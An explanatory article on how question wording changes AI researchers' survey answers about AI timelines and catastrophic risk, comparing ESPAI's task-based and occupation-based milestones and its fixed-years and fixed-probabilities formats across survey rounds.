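# How question wording changes AI researchers' answers about AI risk

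## The surveys and what counts as a wording effect

Most surveys of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers ask when machines will match human workers and how likely advanced AI is to end in catastrophe. Journalists, campaigners and officials quote the answers as expert opinion, but the answers depend partly on the wording of the questions. Researchers who get one version of the question about human-level machines name dates decades later than colleagues who get another, and a change in wording can double the typical estimate of catastrophic risk. One proposal would ban superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. The wording of the question used to measure that agreement could affect the result.

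### Four rounds of one survey

Much of the evidence on wording comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four times. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. All of them had recently published at leading AI venues. For the first two rounds, the team drew on NeurIPS and ICML, the two big machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR, and wrote to everyone whose address it could find.

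The first round's results appeared in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (October 2025), gives the fullest account of the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The figures for the 2024 round come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses, and 2,052 people replied (10%), of whom 1,580 remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts calls this round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which seems inconsistent with the 2,778 people in its previous round.

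The team collected the newest published ESPAI answers in December 2024 and released them in September 2026, so the answers predate all the AI systems that companies released in 2025 and 2026. Of the three earlier rounds, those in 2016 and 2022 took place before ChatGPT existed, and the 2023 round took place in its first year. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a more recent panel, which an MIT-led team ran with 272 experts in late 2025. That team counted a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses as a catastrophe, so its figures can't update a survey about human extinction.

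The ESPAI rounds can be compared with each other because the team has kept the questions almost identical. If it had reworded a question between 2022 and 2023 and the typical forecast had then moved ten years, nobody could tell whether researchers had changed their minds or reacted to the new words. Grace and colleagues even kept a mistake from an earlier round so that the series would stay consistent. Their questions about future dates usually use 10, 20 and 50 years, but the one about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) uses 40 years instead of 50. HLMI is the survey's term for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The only changes the team allows are small edits to outdated task descriptions and new questions.

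The respondents, however, change with each survey. Recruiting from six venues instead of two could by itself have changed the answers, so Grace and colleagues looked separately at the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and found their opinions very similar to those of the whole sample. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that included 296 researchers and recontacted people from the 2016 round, which made it possible to see whether individuals had changed their minds. A fresh sample shows the current field, including newcomers, but can't show whether answers changed because people changed their minds or because the field's membership changed.

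### One respondent in the 2023 survey

A researcher who published at ICML in 2022 gets an email in October 2023 offering her $50 to take a survey on "the future of AI progress". The invitation doesn't mention risk, to avoid attracting mainly people who already worry about it. When she opens the link, the survey software chooses her questions through a series of random draws.

Each respondent answers questions about dates in one of two formats, assigned at random. Half get fixed-probabilities questions and estimate how many years it will be until there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that machines can do a given task. The other half get fixed-years questions and estimate the chance that machines can do it within 10, 20 and 50 years. Respondents keep the same format throughout because the team thought that switching back and forth would confuse people. Each respondent also answers questions about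 4 randomly chosen tasks from a list of 39, which includes folding laundry and writing a bestselling novel, so that each task gets about 250 estimates.

Two of her questions concern outcomes as bad as extinction. The first is on the third page, and every respondent gets it. She has to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% probability among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity. These range from "extremely good" (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) to "extremely bad" (e.g. human extinction). Respondents in 2016 had the same five categories.

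The second question comes at the end, where the software randomly picks one of three versions. All three ask for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The first asks about future AI advances in general, with no time limit. The second asks about human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, and the third adds a limit of 100 years to the general version. Grace and colleagues report 1,321 answers to the general version, 661 to the one about control and 655 to the one with the time limit.

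Those counts have misled people. When a question has 655 answers in a survey of 2,778 researchers, the other three-quarters never saw it, because they were given one of the other two versions. A reader who doesn't know this may conclude that they refused to answer, perhaps because they thought the question silly. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote in October 2025 partly to clear this up, gives the real rates. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. Even the most skipped question, about when the job of AI researcher would become automatable, got answers from 90%. Of those who answered any question, 95% reached the last page.

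Because the software chose the quarter at random, those respondents' answers estimate what all 2,778 would have said, though less precisely. If about half of 655 people give some answer, the true share among all respondents could plausibly be four percentage points higher or lower, against about two points for a sample of 2,778. Dividing the respondents this way lets the team ask many more questions without making anyone answer all of them, and test whether the wording matters.

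### Wording effects and split ballots

A *wording effect* is a difference in answers caused by how a question is put, when the versions ask about the same or nearly the same thing. Grace and colleagues call it a framing effect. People tend to forget that the versions must ask about the same thing. Suppose you ask some of your colleagues how likely they are to be late for tomorrow's meeting, and they say 30% on average. You ask others how likely they are to be on time, and they say 55%. Anyone who isn't late is on time, so the two figures should add up to 100%, and the missing 15 points are a wording effect (or chance, if you asked only a few people). Suppose a third group says they are 5% likely to miss the meeting altogether. That is far below 30%, but the gap isn't a wording effect, because missing a meeting is a different and rarer event than being late.

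The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the classic demonstration of a wording effect in 1981, in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, which Grace and colleagues cite as a reason for using several versions of their questions. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes against it. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, only 22% chose the first programme. Saving 200 out of 600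 people and letting 400 die are the same result, so the 50-point gap comes from the wording.

The two versions may not be quite equivalent, because a careful reader might take "200 will be saved" to mean *at least* 200. Even the standard example therefore depends on a judgment about how readers understand the words.

If the second group had read about a programme under which 500 would die, a drop in its support would have been a sensible response to a worse outcome. Grace and colleagues suggest that a similar difference in severity may partly explain why their results differ from opinion polls on AI and jobs. Gallup asked the public whether AI would reduce the number of jobs, and 75% expected it to. ESPAI respondents rated a harsher scenario, in which near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless, and 47% thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Severity can't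 explain the whole difference, because a Harvard poll about "mass unemployment" found 68% concerned, more than the 50% in a YouGov poll about the milder-sounding "replacement of jobs". These surveys also asked different people and offered different answer choices, so we can't tell how much the wording contributed.

A *split-ballot experiment* avoids this problem by giving different versions of a question to randomly chosen parts of one sample. Random assignment means the groups are alike, on average, in age, speciality, optimism and everything else, so a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the versions. With about 650 people in each group and answers split about evenly, a gap of up to five percentage points could be due to chance.

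The design also gives some protection against a weakness of every voluntary survey, which is that the people who respond may differ from those who don't. In 2023 only 15% of the people the team contacted took part. AI Impacts found that women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Portfolio adds that the researchers who ran the 2024 round think it probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less and less at the venues on the list. Gaps like these can push the overall figure up or down, but they distort a comparison between versions much less, because the same kinds of people are missing from each group.

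A split ballot can't show which version of a question is better. In the preprint of the 2023 results, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that fixed-years questions have repeatedly produced later dates than fixed-probabilities questions, and say they don't know which is more accurate. Random assignment also can't establish that two versions mean the same thing. The survey asks about HLMI, which covers every task, and full automation of labor (FAOL), which covers all occupations, and respondents put FAOL decades later. Whether that gap is a wording effect depends on whether the two milestones are really the same event, and settling that requires an argument about how tasks relate to jobs.

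We can measure a wording effect by comparing versions of a question within one survey round, and a change of opinion over time by comparing answers to the same wording across rounds. A headline comparison between one year's HLMI date and another year's FAOL date can't isolate either effect, because both the wording and the year differ.

### Median, mean and cumulative curve

Suppose five researchers put the chance of a disastrous outcome at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 62%. The *median* is the middle answer when they are sorted, here 5%. The *mean* is the sum divided by five, here 16%. If the highest answer drops from 62% to 12%, the mean falls to 6% but the median stays at 5%. Real answers on AI risk are lopsided in the same way. In the 2024 round, according to Portfolio, the general extinction question had a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. One newspaper could report the first number as the "average"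 view and another the second, and readers would think the researchers disagreed.

Forecasts of dates need one more idea. A *cumulative probability curve* shows, for each future year, the chance that the milestone has arrived by then, so it can only stay level or rise. Each ESPAI respondent supplies three points on such a curve, and the team fits a smooth line through them (a gamma distribution, a standard shape for waiting times). It then averages the heights of everybody's curves, year by year. With five invented people the sum looks like this:

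| Respondent | Chance within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 40 years | Years until own chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 90% | 99% | 8 |
| B | 40% | 75% | 95% | 13 |
| C | 20% | 50% | 85% | 20 |
| D | 5% | 20% | 50% | 40 |
| E | 0% | 5% | 11% | 125 |
| Average | 25% | 48% | 68% | 41 |

The averaged curve passes 50% after about 22 years, which is close to the last column's median of 20 years and far below its mean of 41, which is high only because of E. If one person answered "never", a mean of dates would be meaningless, but the averaged curve would count that person as 0% in every year. When a news story says that researchers expect human-level AI "by" some year, that year is usually when an averaged curve like this one crosses 50%, not a date that most of them named.

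Respondents give the height of the curve at a specified year in the fixed-years format, and the year at which the curve reaches a specified height in the fixed-probabilities format. The two formats should therefore agree if a respondent has one settled curve in mind, because both sets of answers are points on that curve.

### The choices a question writer faces

Anyone who writes a question about AI risk makes the choices below, even if they don't notice. The last column shows whether a perfectly consistent respondent would have to give matching answers to the alternatives. Where the entry is yes, a difference in answers between versions is a wording effect.

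| Choice | Some alternatives | Must the answers match? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Machines can do every task; machines can do every occupation | Disputed |
| Date format | Years until a 50% chance; chance within 20 years | Yes |
| Bad outcome | Extinction alone; extinction or severe disempowerment; anything "extremely bad" | No, some outcomes are broader than others |
| Form of the answer | 5%; 1 in 20; "unlikely"; agree or disagree | Yes for percentages and odds; the others are coarser |
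| Surrounding text | A stated assumption; a list of examples; earlier questions on the topic | No if the text adds an assumption; otherwise yes |
| Reporting | A figure for each version; one figure for all versions together | Does not apply, since respondents have already answered |

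## Asking about tasks or about occupations

ESPAI respondents get one of two questions about when machines will outperform people at all work. In 2023, 1,714 researchers gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, and 774 gave dates for full automation of labor (FAOL), which covers every occupation. The pooled forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116, 69 years later. Differences between groups of researchers look small beside this gap. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues report that respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates put HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else.

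### Why "every task" seems to include every occupation

The two definitions share most of their words.

| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| What machines must do | Every task | Every occupation |
| How well | Better and more cheaply than human workers | The same |
| Must the machines exist? | Machines "can accomplish" the tasks | Machines "could be built" |
| What to ignore | Anything for which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service | The same |
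| Feasibility or adoption | Feasibility | Feasibility |
| Stated assumption | Science continues without major negative disruption | None |
| Questions just before | None about occupations | Four named occupations, then one of the last to be automated |

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do everything a surgeon does. She examines patients, decides whether to operate, cuts, stitches and explains the risks to the family. Each of these is a task, and so are combining the steps and reacting when something goes wrong. The same argument applies to any other job, so once high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists, full automation of labor (FAOL) has arrived as well.

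Machines that can do every occupation can't necessarily do every task, because people do many things that nobody pays them for. A consistent respondent should therefore put FAOL in the same year as HLMI or earlier. The FAOL definition uses the word "task" for an occupation. It also requires only that machines *could* be built, which makes FAOL slightly easier to reach.

Grace and colleagues are more cautious. They say that reaching HLMI seems either to imply FAOL or to suggest that it is close, and in the preprint they call the relationship between tasks and occupations debatable. Read literally, HLMI covers every task, including the long one of running a hospital ward for a year. That rules out a sceptic's distinction between a "task" as a short, well-defined assignment and a job as something that someone must keep going for years. But respondents may not have read the words literally, and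 the distinction matters when machines can do *most* tasks. For example, if a job involves ten steps a day and a machine gets each right 95% of the time, it completes a day without a mistake only 60% of the time, assuming the mistakes are independent.

### The gap in four rounds

The same gap has appeared in every round. The table shows the year in which the pooled forecast reaches 50%, with the number of years after the survey in brackets.

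| Round | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years | FAOL wait divided by HLMI wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 (45) | 2136 (120) | 75 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 (38) | 2164 (142) | 104 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 (24) | 2116 (93) | 69 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 (18) | 2098 (74) | 56 | 4.1 |

The 2024 dates again come from Portfolio, which doesn't give their margin of error or the number of people who answered each question. Published figures for the older rounds also vary slightly. The 2016 FAOL forecast sometimes appears as 122 years, and AI Impacts first published the 2022 HLMI date as 2059. According to the preprint, small changes to the code and the data cleaning moved that date to 2060, so the extra year doesn't reflect a change of opinion.

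The gap between the two milestones, measured in years, has almost halved since 2022. But both waits have become shorter, and FAOL is still about four times as far away as HLMI (last column). The smaller gap therefore isn't evidence that researchers are starting to treat the two milestones as one.

The pooled 2023 forecast also put FAOL later than HLMI at the 10% mark, in 2037 rather than 2027. That gap is 10 years, compared with 69 years at the 50% mark, so the whole FAOL curve looks stretched. If respondents had simply expected occupations to take, say, 15 years longer than tasks, both gaps would be about 15 years. Respondents either disagreed a lot about the length of the extra delay or were very unsure of it themselves.

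The choice of milestone also affects what the survey shows about changes of opinion. Between 2016 and 2022 the HLMI date moved one year earlier, while the FAOL date moved 28 years later. A reader who saw only the HLMI date would have concluded that researchers' expectations had barely changed, when the FAOL date suggested that they had become much more sceptical. Between 2022 and 2023 both dates moved earlier, HLMI by 13 years and FAOL by 48. Grace and colleagues tested these two shifts among respondents given the fixed-probabilities format and found both too large to be due to chance.

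### Possible explanations

Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what causes the gap, and according to Portfolio the team said the same about the 2024 round. Random assignment rules out a difference between the two groups of researchers as the cause, but the questions differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. The team lists four possible causes in the preprint but keeps only two in the journal article, the assumption about science and the preceding questions.

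Only HLMI respondents have to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so a researcher who fears a world war could put FAOL later than HLMI without contradicting herself. The HLMI forecast was 10% for 2027 and 50% for 2047, which suggests roughly 30% for 2037, but the FAOL forecast for 2037 was 10%. If the two milestones are the same event and fear of disruption explains the whole gap, respondents must have thought that disruption would prevent the milestone in two-thirds of the futures in which machines would otherwise have reached it by 2037. AI researchers in general were probably not that pessimistic about the next 14 years, so the assumption probably explains some of the gap, but not most of it.

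The questions asked just before the FAOL question look like a more promising explanation. Respondents first estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an occupation they expect to be among the last automated. This gives them a hard case to consider when they estimate the FAOL date, which is useful because that date depends on the last occupation to become automatable. The HLMI date likewise depends on the hardest task, but the survey doesn't ask HLMI respondents to think of it.

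The forecasts for single tasks suggest that many of them didn't. In 2023 the pooled forecasts reached 50% after 17 years for wiring a new house, 19 years for researching and writing a high-quality machine-learning paper, and 22 years for proving theorems that top mathematics journals would publish. The figure was 27 years for long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, but only 24 years for *every* task. Those two figures don't strictly contradict each other, because machines could outperform human workers without solving problems that no human has solved. But the figure for publishable theorems is 22 years, which leaves only two more years for all the other hard tasks. The chance that machines can do every task by some date can't be higher than the chance that they can do the hardest one by then, and should usually be much lower.

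If this explanation is right, the HLMI dates are too early, because respondents gave them without thinking of hard cases. The examples may also have made the FAOL dates too late, by getting people to dwell on obstacles. The existing data can't show how much each effect contributed to the gap.

The other two explanations come from the team's experience testing the questions. Respondents may have physical work in mind when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks, perhaps because the name "high-level machine intelligence" suggests thinking. Nothing in the definition excludes physical work, so this would be a wording effect.

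Two results suggest that physical work accounts for only part of the gap. First, respondents forecast that AI would be able to wire a house in 17 years, well before HLMI. This isn't conclusive, because a task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could manage it within a year, at any price, while FAOL requires machines to be cheaper than people. Second, respondents listed the occupations they expected to be among the last automated. The largest category was computer and mathematical work with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare practitioners with 56, management with 49 and the arts, entertainment and media with 39. Apart from healthcare and some of the arts, these are mostly desk jobs. AI researchers may overrate the difficulty of their own profession, but if they saw robots' poor dexterity as the main obstacle, they would have named manual trades such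 as plumbing.

Respondents may also have answered as if FAOL required employers to adopt the machines, even though the question is explicitly about feasibility. The mistake is easy to make because "full automation of labor" sounds like an economy in which nobody works. Someone who reads it that way might add decades for licensing rules, trade unions and customers who prefer people, or might think it will never happen. This misreading could produce a gap of any size. It would also produce the stretched curve, because people differ widely in how fast they expect society to adopt new technology. No published study has tested this explanation.

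### What the same respondents' other answers suggest

The 2116 date looks strange next to another answer in the survey. Respondents estimated how likely AI was to be vastly better than people at all professions 30 years after HLMI, and the median answer was 60%. That milestone is harder than FAOL, which only requires machines to be better and cheaper. If the typical respondent thinks the harder milestone will probably follow HLMI within 30 years, then FAOL should reach 50% by about 2077 at the latest. The comparison is rough because it combines a median with a pooled curve. Still, it shows that asking about "professions" doesn't lead researchers to give dates in the next century when the question starts from HLMI.

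In *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the 2023 results, Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the other half of that question, where respondents gave a median chance of only 10% that machines would be vastly better than people two years after HLMI. He argues that machines that can do everything better than people, and that work in a completely different way, would be vastly better from the first day. That is disputable, since a machine that is 5% better than an accountant is not vastly better. But his general complaint that the answers don't fit together also applies to the answers about HLMI and FAOL.

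Grace and colleagues also estimated a date indirectly. They asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it, and extended the trend. If a researcher has worked in an area for five years (the median) and thinks it has covered a fifth of the distance in that time, the area would need another 20 years at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This is only weak support for the earlier date. The calculation ignores any acceleration, which would make the true date earlier. It also gives a typical date for one area, while HLMI requires even the slowest area to reach human level.

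### What an experiment could separate

Split-ballot experiments could test all four explanations. The team could add the assumption about science to the FAOL question for half of the FAOL group. To test the effect of the preceding questions, it could put FAOL first for half of that group, or ask half of the HLMI group to name the last task that machines will master. It could also tell half of the HLMI group that manual work counts, which would move their dates later if people had been leaving it out. To test the explanation about adoption, it could ask one group to estimate both when machines could do all jobs and when they will, since seeing the two questions together makes the distinction clear.

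Researchers could find out whether respondents think "every task" includes every occupation by asking the same people both questions, then asking anyone whose dates differ to explain why. Some would probably change one of their answers. Others might describe work they count as part of a job but not as a task, which would mean they understood the questions to be about different things.

### Other definitions of human-level AI

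HLMI and FAOL are an unusual pair because, read literally, they mean nearly the same thing. Most other definitions of human-level AI describe clearly different milestones, so one would expect researchers to give different dates for them.

Even the abbreviation HLMI has several meanings. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which reports a survey from 2012 and 2013, uses it for a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave 2040 as the year by which such a machine had a 50% chance of existing. Both this survey and ESPAI had respondents assume that science would continue undisrupted, but this survey's milestone was much easier to reach.

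*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a recent review, cites the 69-year gap as a framing effect but mistakenly gives ESPAI's HLMI Müller and Bostrom's definition, the ability to do most professions as well as a typical person. The gap is surprising only because ESPAI's actual definition is more demanding. If ESPAI had asked about most professions, much of the gap would have been a difference in meaning, since machines could do most professions long before they could do all of them.

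In *Forecasting AI Progress*, which reports the 2019 survey, Baobao Zhang and colleagues used a third definition, under which machines had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median worker paid to do them. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes that Zhang's team reworded or altered many of the original questions, which makes it hard to treat their survey as another round of ESPAI. The pooled forecast in Zhang's survey reached 50% in 2060, almost the same as ESPAI's in 2016 and 2022, although its milestone was easier. Perhaps respondents react to the general idea of human-level machines and largely overlook the difference between "every" and "90%", but this is only a guess, because the surveys reached different people in different years.

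The Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert's date was 2050, far earlier than the FAOL dates, even though this definition also refers to occupations. That assumption rules out late answers, so the 2050 date doesn't show that leaving out physical work removes most of the gap. The median expert put an 80% chance on arrival before 2100, so without the assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is closer to 40% than 50%.

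Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, defines its milestones by specific tests. For "weakly general AI", a single system has to pass a set of mostly academic and language tests and play an old video game. For the "first general AI system", it must also pass a long adversarial conversation test and assemble a complicated model car with a robot. Both questions require that somebody has built and announced the system, so feasibility alone isn't enough. In late July 2026, the forecasts were August 2028 for the first milestone and October 2032 for the second. The second system has to do more, so the four-year difference isn't a wording effect.

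| Definition | Work covered | Whom AI must match or beat | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI's HLMI, 2023 | Every task | Human workers, at lower cost | 2047 |
| ESPAI's FAOL, 2023 | Every occupation | Human workers, at lower cost | 2116 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions | A typical person | 2040 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | The median worker | 2060 |
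| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Every mainly non-physical occupation | The 90th-percentile professional | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI, 2026 | A few fixed tests | Set scores | 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system, 2026 | Harder tests, including robotics | Set scores | 2032 |

Some researchers say that AGI is already here if the definition is loose enough. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026 and defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian press report, 22.3% said that it already exists. The sample is small. A researcher could also hold this view and still forecast 2042 for "every task", so the two results don't show that the field is hopelessly divided.

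### What the question should specify

Anyone who asks about a capability first has to choose between tasks and jobs. A question about tasks should say which ones and how well machines must do them. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) specifies both. It draws on over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text-based tasks, and projects that by 2030 AI will complete most such tasks at "minimally sufficient quality" with 88% to 97% success, if recent trends continue. The study leaves out physical work, and "minimally sufficient" is a far lower standard than "better than human workers". A headline that omitted these qualifications could turn the projection into a forecast that AI will be able to do nearly all work by 2030.

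A question about jobs should make clear whether machines must do the whole job or only part of it. In an Anthropic study, *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked people how much of their current work AI would be able to do by 2030. Over half of Anthropic's staff expected at least 80%, compared with 5% of US workers. Both groups were asked about the share of their own work, so the gap reflects differences in their jobs and expectations rather than in the milestone. People can answer this question from what they know of their own jobs, without having to imagine every occupation in the world. But the answers can't be turned into a date for full automation, because the last 20% of a job may take much longer to automate than the first 80%.

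The writer should also say whether physical work counts and whether machines must be cheaper than people. A robot that wires a house for a million dollars can do the job, but not more cheaply than an electrician. If the question is about feasibility, a short instruction may not keep respondents from thinking about adoption, so it is safer to describe a situation in which the machines exist and nobody uses them. A version that covers all of this might read: "In what year will it first be possible to build machines that can do the whole of every job that exists today, including manual jobs, at least as well as a typical worker and at a lower total cost? Count a job even if the law forbids using the machines for it or no employer wants them."

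## Asking for a year or for a probability

ESPAI respondents who get the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) see one of two versions. In the questionnaire AI Impacts (2022) posted online, the fixed-probabilities version begins "How many years until you expect" and the fixed-years version begins "How likely is it that HLMI exists". Both versions define HLMI the same way and assume that science continues undisrupted, so this comparison is cleaner than the one between tasks and occupations, where several things differ at once.

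In 2023, the pooled forecast reached 50% after 17 years among people who gave years and after 34 years among people who gave probabilities. Grace and colleagues weighted the two groups equally and reported 2047. The headline date would have been 2040 if they had used only the year format and 2057 if they had used only the probability format.

### Why the answers should agree

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* calls the two formats logically equivalent, because both ask for points on the same cumulative curve.

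Each respondent sees only one format, so a contradiction can only appear between the two groups. We can check for one by comparing their medians. Suppose half the people asked for years say there will be a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years. If they are consistent, they would all give a probability of at least 50% if asked about HLMI within 20 years. The other group is drawn at random from the same population, so about half of its members should also give 50% or more when asked the 20-year question. Their median answer should therefore be about 50%.

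In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data, Adamczewski (2024) also notes that taking the median of the years gives the same curve as taking the median of the probabilities. Taking means can give two different curves.

### The 2023 medians

The table gives the median answers to each question, for HLMI and for full automation of labor (FAOL), as Adamczewski reports them.

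| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

Respondents who gave years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, while those who gave probabilities gave it only a 30% chance in that time. The second group's estimates reached 10% at 10 years and 50% at 40 years, both twice as late as the first group's 5 and 20 years. The pooled figures of 17 and 34 years have the same ratio, so the effect doesn't come from the way the team fits and averages curves.

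Individual researchers differed from one another by more than the two formats did. Among those who gave years, the middle 70% put a 50% chance of HLMI between 7 and 50 years away. Among those who gave probabilities, the middle 70% put the chance of HLMI within 20 years between 4% and 75%. Knowing which format a researcher answered in would therefore help little in guessing her forecast. But the headline figure is based on the middle of the group, which the format shifts by a factor of two.

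For FAOL, the gap is much smaller where we can measure it. People asked for a year gave 40 years for a 10% chance and 70 years for a 50% chance. A straight line between those answers gives about 23% at 50 years, while people asked for a probability gave 10%. At low probabilities, the two groups can't differ by many percentage points because neither can go below zero. They may differ more at higher probabilities, but we can't compare their medians at 50% because the median among people asked for a probability never rose above 10%.

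Adamczewski found a larger difference for a nearer milestone, when machines could do the job of a retail salesperson. Respondents asked for probabilities gave a median chance of 50% by 2043. Among those asked for years, about 85% put the 50% point in 2043 or earlier, so a typical view in one format was unusually cautious in the other. The first group gave a median chance of 90% by 2073, while the 85th-percentile answer in the second group put the 90% point before 2073.

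### Earlier surveys

The same effect appeared in 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports raw medians for many milestones. In some cases, the year one group named is also a year the other group was asked about, so we can compare their answers directly without interpolating.

| Milestone, 2016 | Within | Chance according to people who gave years | Chance according to people who gave probabilities |
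|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 years | 50% | 50% |
| Truck driver | 20 years | 90% | 75% |
| Retail salesperson | 20 years | 90% | 60% |
| Surgeon | 50 years | 90% | 50% |
| AI researcher | 50 years | 50% | 10% |
| HLMI | 40 years | 50% | 30% |
| FAOL | 50 years | 10% | 3% |

The HLMI row shows how to separate a wording effect from a change of opinion. In 2016, respondents asked for a year put the 50% point 40 years away, while those asked for a probability gave that date a 30% chance. In 2023, the two groups again gave 50% and 30% respectively, but for a date only 20 years away. Opinion had shifted a lot, and the formats still differed by 20 percentage points. Comparing the 40 years given by the first group in 2016 with the 40 years at which the second group's median reached 50% in 2023 would wrongly suggest that nothing had changed.

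The shift between 2022 and 2023 also remains after this check. Grace and colleagues point out that even the later of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years, was sooner than the 2022 combined forecast of about 37 years.

Statistical models can also measure the effect while allowing for differences between respondents. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang and colleagues found that people who gave years had timelines 57% shorter than people who gave probabilities. At that rate, a 40-year timeline in the probability format corresponds to about 17 years in the year format. When the model included both the researchers' backgrounds and the features of the survey, only the format significantly predicted their timelines.

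In the corresponding model for 2016, the difference was about 29%, with a margin of error from almost zero to about 50%. Researchers' backgrounds mattered more in that round. Those who had studied in North America as undergraduates gave timelines almost three times as long as those who had studied in Asia. The 2016 margin is too wide to tell whether the format effect has grown since then, and Zhang's team used an easier definition of human-level AI, which makes the results harder to compare.

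### Tasks where the gap disappears

AI Impacts writes that for most of the 32 narrow tasks in the 2016 survey, people gave later forecasts when asked for the probability within a fixed number of years than when asked for a year. The raw medians are more mixed. For 17 tasks, the median answer from people asked for a year put the 50% point at exactly 10, 20 or 50 years, which were dates the other group was asked about. That group's median probability was below 50% for eight of these tasks, exactly 50% for six and above 50% for three.

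The result is much clearer at the 90% point. The same kind of comparison is possible for 16 tasks, and the people who gave probabilities were less confident for 14 of them. For example, the people who gave years expected a 50% chance in 10 years, and a 90% chance in 20, that AI could produce a song indistinguishable from a new Taylor Swift song. The people who gave probabilities were more optimistic about 10 years, at 60%, but gave only 75% for 20 years.

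Each task had between 24 and 52 respondents, divided between the formats, so a single comparison like this one could easily be due to chance. The pattern across all the tasks is harder to attribute to chance. For most narrow tasks, the two groups roughly agreed on when AI would become more likely than not to be able to do the task, but disagreed on how soon after that it would become nearly certain. For HLMI, they disagreed about the whole curve.

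### Intervals that are too narrow

Research on how people estimate uncertain quantities may explain the task results. Someone who names the years for a 10% and a 90% chance gives a range that should contain the true date 80% of the time. People usually make such ranges too narrow when they estimate facts they don't know, such as the length of a river. In *When 90% Confidence Intervals Are 50% Certain* (2005), Karl Halvor Teigen and Magne Jørgensen asked people for 90% ranges and then asked how sure they were that the ranges held the right answer. People were often only about 50% sure. The ranges also stayed about the same width whether the instructions asked for more or less confidence.

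Peter Juslin, Pia Wennerholm and Henrik Olsson compared several answer formats in *Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (1999) and found that people were much more overconfident when they had to produce ranges than when they stated how likely something was. The knowledge involved was the same, so the format seems to create much of the overconfidence.

If AI researchers behave this way, those who give years will start from a best guess and add too little on either side, so their 90% dates will be too early. *Chance date bias*, a short AI Impacts note on the 2016 results, observes that the fixed-years answers form slightly flatter curves, which is consistent with this explanation. The answers about narrow tasks are also consistent with it, since they disagreed mostly at the 90% point.

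But an overly narrow range is too narrow at both ends, so its 10% date should be too late. In 2023, the 10% date for HLMI was earlier instead, at 5 years rather than 10, and the 50% date also moved. Narrow ranges can make a curve too steep but can't halve all of its dates, so something else must be causing the HLMI answers to differ.

### The listed years as hints

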